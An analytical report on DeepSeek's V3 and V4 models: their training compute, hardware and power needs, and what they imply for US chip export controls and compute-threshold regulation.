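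V4-Flash is more relevant to what small clusters can train. Its pre-training took three-quarters as much computation as V3's, and its base model beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3 with the same number of parameters, on 17 of 24 benchmarks. DeepSeek also reports that, given plenty of time to reason, V4-Flash performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks. If so, a cluster like V3's could still pre-train a model close to the frontier in reasoning in 2026, and pre-training would take about six weeks.

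This does not mean that DeepSeek used such a cluster. Post-training has also grown. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks, then trained a single model to imitate them. Post-training accounted for 0.2 per cent of V3's reported GPU-hours, but V4's share could be much larger.

### Which chips trained V4

Reports about V4's hardware contradict each other. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report by the news site The Information that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Unnamed sources said that the chips were first installed in data centres in countries that allowed their sale, and that after the server suppliers had inspected them, the equipment was taken apart and shipped to China.

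In February 2026 a senior US official gave a similar account in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the US government knew. By contrast, Tom's Hardware wrote after V4's release that DeepSeek had trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips. The article mentions that Huawei confirmed V4 worked on its Ascend systems from the first day, but this concerns running the finished model, not training it.

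The V4 paper gives only indirect evidence of which chips trained the model. DeepSeek built V4's training software on V3's, which was written for Nvidia GPUs, and the code it published for exchanging data between experts is also for Nvidia chips. The company tested that exchange method on Ascend chips too, but the speeds it reports are for running models, not training them. This evidence makes it more likely that at least part of the training used Nvidia chips, but it does not show which generation or how many.

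### How far behind V4 was

DeepSeek says V4-Pro falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, which suggests a lag of three to six months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and estimated the lag at about eight months. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, whereas by DeepSeek's figures it matched models that were only two months old.

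CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated each model's ability roughly as examiners compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. On its scale, a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were therefore more than 12 times V4-Pro's.

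The gap was widest on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test that DeepSeek did report, they scored 90 and 96 per cent. This may be because developers tune their models towards well-known tests, or because test questions get into the training text.

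CAISI is not neutral, since its parent agency, NIST, says its tasks include assessing China's position in AI competition. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. I give its estimate more weight than DeepSeek's. CAISI's estimate is also a reason to read DeepSeek's table for V3 with some caution, because most of those benchmarks were public too.

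### V3 by the standards of 2026

V3 was near-frontier only at the time of its release. The table shows how much scores changed in about 16 months. DeepSeek tested the first three models, and CAISI tested the last three.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 49.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 42.0% |
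| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 90% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 81% |

At its release, V3 was 6 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond. By spring 2026 it was 37 points behind GPT-5.5 and got about ten times as many questions wrong as GPT-5.5 did. Part of the difference comes from the newer models' long reasoning, which V3 did not use. Results on SWE-bench Verified also depend on the software that connects the model to the code. According to Hugging Face's article on *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's own figure for V4-Pro on that test is 80.6 per cent, nearly 7 points above CAISI's.

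V4-Pro's April version has itself fallen behind newer models. It scores 31 on the intelligence index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 38 for Claude Sonnet 5 (*Claude Sonnet 5 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*).

DeepSeek has continued to reduce the arithmetic per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main part and another 196 billion in a component called Engram. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating an answer, both less than half of V3's 37 billion.

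## How much power the training run needed

DeepSeek did not publish how much power V3's training used, so it has to be calculated. The final run probably drew 2.5 to 3 megawatts (MW) on average, including cooling. Less favourable assumptions give up to 3.7 MW.

### From GPUs to a whole site

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* presumes that the H800 matches the H100 apart from its deliberate limits, so the same rating should apply. For 2,048 GPUs, that comes to 1.4 MW.

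The GPUs sit in servers of eight, which also contain ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Each server is rated to draw at most 10.2 kilowatts (kW), which comes to 2.6 MW for V3's 256 servers. The site also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in its power supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. EPRI puts it below 1.3 for most very large AI data centres. Adding 20 to 30 per cent for this overhead brings the maximum for V3's site to between 3.1 and 3.4 MW.

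Servers draw less than their rated power during training. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The server drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. A stress test that loaded the GPUs, processors and memory as heavily as possible reached only 8.43 kW.

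Measurements of a single server reveal little about how much power the network uses in a large training run. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, therefore added data from a cloud company that had trained a model of GPT-3's size on 64 servers. Each server averaged 7.67 kW, including its share of the network between servers. This is the best available proxy for V3's training, although the 64-server run lasted just under an hour.

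| What the sum includes | Calculation | MW |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs only, rated | 2,048 × 700 W | 1.4 |
| Whole servers, rated | 256 × 10.2 kW | 2.6 |
| Whole site, rated | 2.6 MW plus 20 to 30% | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| Servers and network, measured | 256 × 7.67 kW | 2.0 |
| The same with storage | 2.0 MW plus 5% (assumed) | 2.1 |
| Whole site, measured | 2.1 MW plus 20 to 30% | 2.5 to 2.7 |

V3's servers may have drawn more power than those in the benchmark, because DualPipe overlapped computation with communication. But the GPUs were also idle for about 10 per cent of each step because of gaps in the pipeline. If every server had drawn as much power as in the stress test, the result would be 10 per cent higher, or just under 3 MW at most.

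Cooling is more uncertain because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres and has not said how efficient they are. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for sites that do not belong to the biggest cloud companies. With that value, the measured figure rises to 2.9 MW and the rated one to 3.7 MW.

A separate estimate also gives 3.7 MW. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, calculate that training GPT-3 in FP8 costs 54.2 cents per million tokens at $1.42 per GPU-hour, which implies that each GPU processes 2.6 million tokens an hour. They estimate that training uses 2.46 joules per token, so the power is 1.8 kW per GPU, including the rest of the site. But they estimated the power from the components and a typical PUE, so the measurements from real servers deserve more weight.

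EPRI gives "around 3 MW" for V3 in a footnote. Like all the other estimates, this figure depends on DeepSeek's reported number of GPUs, so it cannot be used to check that number.

The electrical supply has to be larger than the average draw. At Brookhaven, each rack holds five servers and has a 70 kW supply, which Latif and colleagues found was enough for a sixth. V3's servers would fill 52 such racks, which would have a combined supply of 3.6 MW, excluding cooling. If training stopped after a crash, the servers' draw would fall to about 0.5 MW, because each idle server draws 1.86 kW.

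### Energy over the whole run

The final run lasted about 57 days. At 2.5 to 2.7 MW it used 3.4 to 3.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, and at 3.7 MW it would have used 5 GWh. The lower range is about what 310 to 340 average US households use in a year, based on the 10,791 kilowatt-hours per household that Patel and Nishball cite. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity would cost roughly $350,000, or 6 per cent of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the run.

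The energy estimate is safer than the power estimate because it depends on GPU-hours, whatever the size of the cluster.

### Larger runs and larger sites

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s. The same method gives a power draw of 19 to 21 MW for those GPUs, nearly eight times that of V3's cluster, and they ran for longer. Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours come to 37 to 40 GWh, about 11 times V3's total. Llama used around 9 joules per training token, compared with about 0.8 for V3.

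Patel and Nishball estimate 8.8 joules per token for Llama, or 37 GWh for 15 trillion tokens. The agreement is partly luck, because they assume more power per GPU but offset this by assuming that the GPUs run at 54 per cent of their BF16 peak, whereas Meta reached 41 per cent.

| Training run or site | MW | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.5 to 2.7 | Average draw with cooling, calculated |
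| Llama 3.1 405B | 19 to 21 | Average draw with cooling, calculated |
| GPT-4 | 22 | Estimate by EPRI |
| Largest training runs of 2025 | 100 to 150 | Peak demand with cooling, estimate by EPRI |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI), November 2026 | 824 | Capacity for computing equipment, estimate by Epoch AI |
| Colossus 2 (xAI), November 2026 | 946 | Capacity for computing equipment, estimate by Epoch AI |
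| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon), November 2026 | 1,037 | Capacity for computing equipment, estimate by Epoch AI |

Measured by peak site capacity, the largest training runs of 2025 needed 30 to 50 times as much power as V3. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the company trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 H100s, is at the top of that range. Even in 2019, the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had a larger power capacity than V3's cluster, at 13 MW according to Epoch AI.

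The 2026 figures leave out cooling, so they should be compared with the 2.6 MW rating of V3's servers. New Carlisle has about 400 times that capacity. A site can serve many users and jobs at once, so a single training run there is not necessarily 400 times as large. Epoch AI also expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

### The rest of DeepSeek's GPUs

The final run used only a small part of the hardware that DeepSeek may have had. Patel and colleagues attribute about 20,000 H800s and H100s to DeepSeek and High-Flyer. These would need 30 MW at the 1.5 kW per GPU that EPRI uses for large clusters, or 24 to 26 MW based on the measured server figures if all of them are busy. The A100s and H20s in the same estimate would add to this.

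The GPUs are spread out and also do other work, so there may be no single site that draws 30 MW, and only part of that power supported V3. Patel and colleagues say AI laboratories generally own far more GPUs than they commit to one run because it is hard to bring them together.

V3's experiments did not necessarily need a bigger site than the final run, since a developer can run them one after another. If Lambert's guess is right, including the experiments would raise V3's electricity use to between 10 and 18 GWh, which a 3 MW site could supply in five to nine months. More GPUs let researchers test many ideas at once and finish sooner.

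### The same run on newer chips

With Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, a developer could repeat V3's pre-training in the same 54 days with about a third as many GPUs. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives training speeds for V3 on two of these chips, the GB200 and GB300. To finish in 54 days, the cluster must process 3.16 million tokens per second.

| Chip | Tokens per second per GPU | GPUs needed (calculated) | Site capacity per GPU | Site capacity (calculated) |
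|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, DeepSeek's run | 1,542 | 2,048 | 1.5 kW | 3.1 MW |
| GB200 | 4,020 | 785 | 2.4 kW | 1.9 MW |
| GB300 | 4,730 | 668 | 3.5 kW | 2.3 MW |

Power falls less than the number of chips because each newer chip draws more. The figures for power capacity per newer GPU come from Epoch AI's calculations for planned sites, so the GB300's apparent disadvantage may not be real. The speed figure for the GB300 may also be out of date. In June 2026 NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reported that GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems of the same size. If that speedup applied to V3, about 490 GB300s and 1.7 MW would be enough.

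A developer willing to wait longer could use a much smaller site. Nvidia ran its V3 benchmark on 256 GB200s. At the speed it measured, those GPUs would finish the pre-training in 166 days and draw about 0.6 MW. If each GPU ran just as fast, a single rack of 72 GB200s would take 590 days and draw less than 0.2 MW.

Memory sets a limit near that size. V3's parameters and the data that training keeps for each one take up about 9,400 gigabytes, which would fill 49 GB200s. On a 72-GPU rack, this leaves about 60 gigabytes per GPU for intermediate results. Nvidia's engineers count 131 gigabytes of these results per GPU in 16-bit training but describe ways to cut about 85 gigabytes. V3 might therefore just fit into one rack.

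Link speed also limits how far a cluster can shrink, because fewer GPUs have fewer network cards to move the same amount of data. On V3's cluster, transferring tokens to and from the experts took an estimated 17 to 21 days in total. With 785 GPUs and the same network card for each, it would take 44 to 54 days, which is nearly or fully as long as the whole run. DualPipe could hardly overlap that much communication with computation.

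The GB200 avoids this problem because its rack connects 72 GPUs over NVLink, at 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, counting both directions. Nvidia's engineers spread V3's experts over 64 GPUs, so the exchange stays within the rack. They found that the next bottleneck was the CPUs, which could not issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPUs busy.

### Whether such savings reduce total demand

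After R1's release, some analysts thought that efficient training might make many planned data centres unnecessary. S&P Global's *Potential impacts of DeepSeek on datacenters and energy demand* (2025) calculated that training with a tenth of the GPUs could cut AI's energy demand by as much as 95 per cent. It compared V3's 2,048 H800s with an estimated 20,000 A100s for GPT-4, and assumed that the H800 draws less power than the A100, although it actually draws more. EPRI's figures of 22 MW for GPT-4 and 3 MW for V3 imply a cut of 86 per cent, and only in the power needed for a single training run.

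The opposite view is that greater efficiency raises total electricity use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If training a model of a given quality takes a tenth of the electricity, total use still rises when developers do more than ten times as much training.

*Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2025) gives two reasons to expect this increase. Developers have always used efficiency gains to build better models, and today's models are still too unreliable for much professional work. Lower prices should also attract so many new users that total computing increases. S&P Global also expected cheaper models to speed up adoption.

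Past growth fits the first reason. EPRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Yet the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. Longer runs and more efficient chips offset part of that growth, but the power these runs need has still more than doubled each year.

Demand has continued to rise since DeepSeek's release. The four largest US cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, 84 per cent more than in 2024, and Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 to $700 billion for 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Data centres now use 4 to 5 per cent of US electricity, and EPRI's 2026 study projects that they will use 9 to 17 per cent by 2030. Energy Central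 notes that this projected range is 60 per cent higher than EPRI's 2024 projection.

These figures contradict the prediction that DeepSeek's methods would soon reduce total demand. They are weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, because spending and computing were already growing fast before V3 and might have grown as much without it. Patel and colleagues provided the most direct evidence of an effect in January 2025, when they reported that DeepSeek's models had already affected H100 and H200 prices by creating new demand, though they called the Jevons paradox overhyped.

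The growth also depends on customers paying for it. MacCarthy and Klaus doubt they will pay enough and cite an estimate from the investment firm Sequoia Capital that AI companies would need $600 billion in annual revenue to justify what they spend on Nvidia's chips. If that revenue does not come, developers could cut back their data centres no matter how efficient training becomes.

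## What the case means for export controls and oversight of computing

DeepSeek's success with V3 and R1 set off a dispute over US export controls on AI chips. The company had trained a near-frontier model on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time, using a far smaller cluster than its US rivals. Critics concluded that the controls had failed. Defenders answered that the controls had hardly taken effect when DeepSeek got its chips, and that their purpose was to limit how many chips China could buy.

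### The case against the controls

John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. He wrote that engineers have little reason to use chips efficiently when they can always get more, and that the controls pushed engineers in China to find methods that need less computing power. In his view, once China can also make leading chips, it will have both efficient methods and plenty of capacity. He would rather see the United States stay ahead by investing at home and adopting regulation that favours innovation.

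Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than US competitors. It attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data. That explanation is incomplete for V3, because the largest saving in training came from the mixture-of-experts design.

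In *Questionable Effectiveness of US Export Controls*, the economist Eichengreen (2025) also describes harms outside AI. China has retaliated with export controls on rare earths that American producers need, and he considers faster Chinese development an even more serious threat.

### The case for them

Heim and Huang write in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023. Before then, Nvidia could sell the H800 in China, and it performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Hardware controls also take time to work, because companies keep using the data centres they already have. Heim and Huang expect a shortage to appear when Chinese companies need to expand or replace their data centres.

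In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen explains how the gap in the 2022 rule arose. US officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to develop a new chip for China. But Nvidia's chips contain fuses that let the company switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia used these fuses to slow the links on A100s, turning them into A800s, and the H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until ten months later.

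Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to the end of October 2023, including chips for purposes other than AI. At $12,500 to $30,000 each, V3's 2,048 GPUs would have cost $26 to $61 million, less than 1 per cent of those sales.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that if the government had closed the gap sooner, DeepSeek might have had to train on the H20. The H100 computes 6.7 times as fast as that chip. If V3's training had slowed by the same factor, pre-training on 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year. To finish in 54 days, DeepSeek would have needed nearly 14,000 of them.

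Amodei defends the controls on different grounds, as a way to stop China from building the most powerful AI systems. In January 2025 he expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argues that a buyer can hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He doesn't believe that the controls' designers ever meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, so he doesn't see V3 as a test of whether the controls work. His company competes with DeepSeek and would benefit if DeepSeek had fewer chips.

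### What V3 can settle

V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule failed, and defenders of the controls largely agree. But it is weak evidence for or against the 2023 rule, since DeepSeek could have bought all its H800s before that rule took effect. Ball (2025) similarly argued in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that DeepSeek had exposed weaknesses in US AI policy without invalidating the controls.

The argument that it is too early to judge has since weakened. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, two and a half years after the stricter rule. Amodei had estimated that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind US models. If the controls had become more effective every year, the gap should have grown. But the two estimates use different methods, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows which chips trained V4. If the reports of smuggled Blackwell chips are true, V4 is evidence of a failure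 of enforcement more than of the rule itself.

Villasenor's claim that chip scarcity produced the efficiency is harder to support. DeepSeek's engineers were already economising before the export rules existed, and most of the techniques that made V3's training efficient would also have helped on H100s.

Scarcity also makes it harder to discover efficient methods, because researchers find them by running experiments. RAND adds that if having less computing power led to better ideas, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. This is a fair objection to the general claim, though a critic could reply that scarcity helps only companies that already have enough chips and skilled engineers, as DeepSeek did.

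In an interview quoted by Heim and Huang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the chip shortage as the main obstacle: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Heim and Huang also cite him as admitting to a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. But in the passage they quote, he said that DeepSeek needed four times as much computing power to get the same result, half of it because it used data less efficiently. That is a gap in methods, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity had already made Chinese developers more efficient than their US rivals.

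### A network for 16,384 GPUs

Zhao and colleagues blame "policy and regulatory constraints" for limiting a network designed for up to 16,384 GPUs to just over two thousand.

A cluster of the planned size would have had eight times as many GPUs. At V3's speed per GPU, it could have finished the pre-training in about a week. More likely, DeepSeek would have trained a larger model. In the 54 days that V3's pre-training took, the planned cluster could have performed 2.6 to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If the export controls did hold DeepSeek to an eighth of the planned size, they greatly reduced its computing power, even though they did not prevent V3.

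The statement is limited evidence. Zhao and colleagues do not name the policies, so they may have meant Chinese rules as well as American ones. They also describe only one network, not everything DeepSeek owned. SemiAnalysis believes that DeepSeek and its parent had access to about 10,000 H800s. If so, the company could have connected more of them and chose to use them elsewhere. A full cluster would also have cost $205 to $492 million for the GPUs alone, and the paper does not indicate that DeepSeek had set this money aside. The company also has a reason to stress the restrictions, since they make its engineering look more impressive.

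Still, the statement counts against Amodei's view that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than US laboratories, but it supports his more important claim that controls can limit the number of chips in one place. The critics can accept that claim too, because they argue that two thousand chips were enough to train a near-frontier model.

### The rules at the end of 2026

US policy has since both tightened and loosened. In January 2026 BIS began to review case by case some exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, naming Nvidia's H200 as an example. The H800 would also fall within both limits, so chips like those used to train V3 could again qualify for a licence.

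In November 2026 the agency tightened the rules on renting computing power. It had decided in 2009 that providing it through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. Data centres in other countries could therefore serve Chinese customers with chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls this way (BIS, 2026).

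According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count together towards this limit. Centres that were already providing this much have 90 days to get a licence.

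An H800 or H100 scores just under 16,000 on this scale, so the limit corresponds to about 760 of them. V3's cluster would be 2.7 times the limit. The rule therefore covers rented clusters of V3's size, but it doesn't make such training impossible, because 760 GPUs would complete the same pre-training in about five months at V3's speed per GPU.

The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely transit points for restricted chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) connects the rule's timing to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Deals of that size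 did attract scrutiny, as Amodei would expect, but some of the chips may have reached China anyway. This is a reason to doubt that purchases above $10 billion are as hard to hide as he suggests.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws and proposals use the FLOP in a model's training to decide which models need oversight. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. The table compares several thresholds with V3's pre-training, which took 3.3 to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP depending on how one counts attention.

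| Rule or proposal | Threshold, FLOP | V3 relative to the threshold (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, withdrawn in January 2025: reporting to the government | 10²⁶ | 3 to 4% |
| US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since rescinded: export of closed model weights | 10²⁶ | 3 to 4% |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | 10²⁶ | 3 to 4% |
| EU AI Act of 2024: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 33 to 41% |
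| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: ban | 10²⁴ | 3.3 to 4.1 times |
| The same draft: approval and monitoring | 10²² | 330 to 410 times |

V3 falls below every threshold in the laws and orders. The Diffusion Rule would also have excluded it because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, and the rule covered only closed weights, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

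A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B shows that such a threshold can be a poor measure of ability. Llama's pre-training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's figure, so it is presumed under the AI Act to pose systemic risk. V3 did better on nearly all of DeepSeek's benchmarks but is not covered by the presumption. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

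The method of counting can determine whether a model near the EU's threshold exceeds it. The rule of thumb puts V4-Pro's pre-training at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 per cent below the threshold, but this figure excludes attention and post-training. Adding Lambert's guess about experiments would bring V3's total to between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the AI Act counts computation that went into the model itself, which excludes most experiments.

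One could set the threshold lower. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit V3 exceeded. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation it takes to reach dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

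A ban at that level would stop the development of many useful models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal gives up benefits and that the political will for it does not exist. A fixed threshold would also soon become outdated, because better algorithms and data keep making models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable. The draft therefore allows governments to change the thresholds and restricts research into more efficient training. The research restrictions would be much harder to enforce than a limit on hardware, since ideas can spread without physical shipments. DeepSeek, for example, published most of V3's methods within a day of releasing the model.

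### What a small site means for oversight

The largest AI data centres are hard to miss because they cover large areas and need hundreds of megawatts, which usually involves power companies and local authorities. V3's final run needed perhaps 3 MW, and many ordinary commercial data centres draw as much. Electricity use alone therefore can't distinguish near-frontier training from other computing at this scale.

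The small size of V3's training site shows a weakness in oversight that looks only for big facilities. It would still find the sites where companies train the strongest models, because those remain far larger than V3's, but it could miss a developer who is a year or so behind them. Newer chips add to the problem, since a cluster of GB200s could repeat V3's pre-training in the same time at a site with a capacity of about 1.9 MW.

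Counting chips is a better approach. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. V3's cluster was 128 times that size. At the speed per GPU achieved in V3's training, 16 GPUs would need 19 years to repeat the pre-training and nearly six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the limit is set in H100-equivalents, faster chips would not weaken it, but better algorithms would.

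Counting works only if governments know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because few companies make advanced chips and frontier training takes thousands of them. They would combine supply-chain records with reporting duties, inspections, whistleblower reports and signs such as power use. New chips would be easier to follow than the millions already sold, which governments would first have to locate.

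### Where control is still possible

Chip sales remain the most obvious point of control, but Amodei's argument about export controls concerns millions of chips. A cluster like V3's contains about two thousand, worth well under a tenth of the $1 billion that he thinks a buyer can hide. By his reasoning, export controls could prevent a country from matching the largest clusters and still not stop a determined company from training another V3.

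Cloud providers can see more than a chip seller can. They know how many GPUs a customer rents and for how long, and the new US rule requires some of them to find out who ultimately owns the customer. This doesn't help regulators oversee companies that own their hardware, as DeepSeek mostly does.

Developers also need chips for experiments. Heim and Huang suggest that DeepSeek learned to use few chips because it had many earlier, including 10,000 A100s. These experiments make a company at the forefront of research easier to notice than if it used chips only for its final training run. A company that copies published methods needs fewer experiments. Arcee, for example, reused much of DeepSeek's design for Trinity Large, although its first attempts still failed.

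Those failures also show that skilled staff are still a limiting factor. Allen attributes part of DeepSeek's success to its origins in algorithmic trading, where companies compete to make their computers a fraction of a second faster. US laboratories told CSIS that they recruit from the same industry. But expertise is hard for a government to control. DeepSeek's technical team appears to have trained almost entirely in China, so US limits on visas or university places would have made little difference.

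Export controls may affect how widely a model is used more than whether someone can train it. AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their computing power to run models, according to Heim and Huang, so a shortage of chips raises costs and limits the number of users. They expect this to matter for uses that need a lot of computing, such as mass surveillance, and much less for a single person using a model.

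None of these measures can recall a model once its weights are public, so oversight of training has an effect only before release. Anyone can download V3, and one server is enough to run it for a single user.

### Rising frontier, falling costs

Defenders of chip controls argue that more efficient training makes large clusters more valuable. Heim and Huang distinguish an "access effect", which lets smaller developers reach an existing level of ability, from a "performance effect", which lets those with more chips go further. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, a company with 100,000 GPUs can use it as well as one with 2,000. Amodei expects companies to put all such savings into smarter models, as they have before. On this view, a country with more chips keeps its lead, and V3 gives it little reason to worry.

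This argument works for competition, where what matters is who is ahead, but less well for dangers that depend on a fixed level of ability. A model that can give a small group substantial help with a biological weapon, for example, is dangerous whether or not better models exist elsewhere. The computation needed to reach that level of ability falls every year after a model first reaches it.

The speed of this fall determines how long a government has to prepare. RAND reports that over the past 12 years, better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP would be achievable after a little over three years with a run like V3's, which used about a thirtieth of that. If cost falls fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, it would take about two and a half years. Both rates are averages over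 many kinds of task, and the requirements for a particular dangerous ability could fall much faster or more slowly.

The dangers people worry about most may also not have such fixed levels, because defences can improve in the meantime, partly with the help of stronger models. Software companies can use a frontier model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with a cheaper one, which would raise the level of ability an attacker needs. Biological threats may be harder to defend against, since vaccines and protective equipment take time to produce even when a model helps design them.

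Heim and Huang accept that AI abilities will spread whatever governments do about chips. They think controls can delay this spread, and want governments to use the delay to identify new risks and build defences against harmful uses of AI. A few years' delay would help a lot if governments did this, but much less if they relied on the controls alone.
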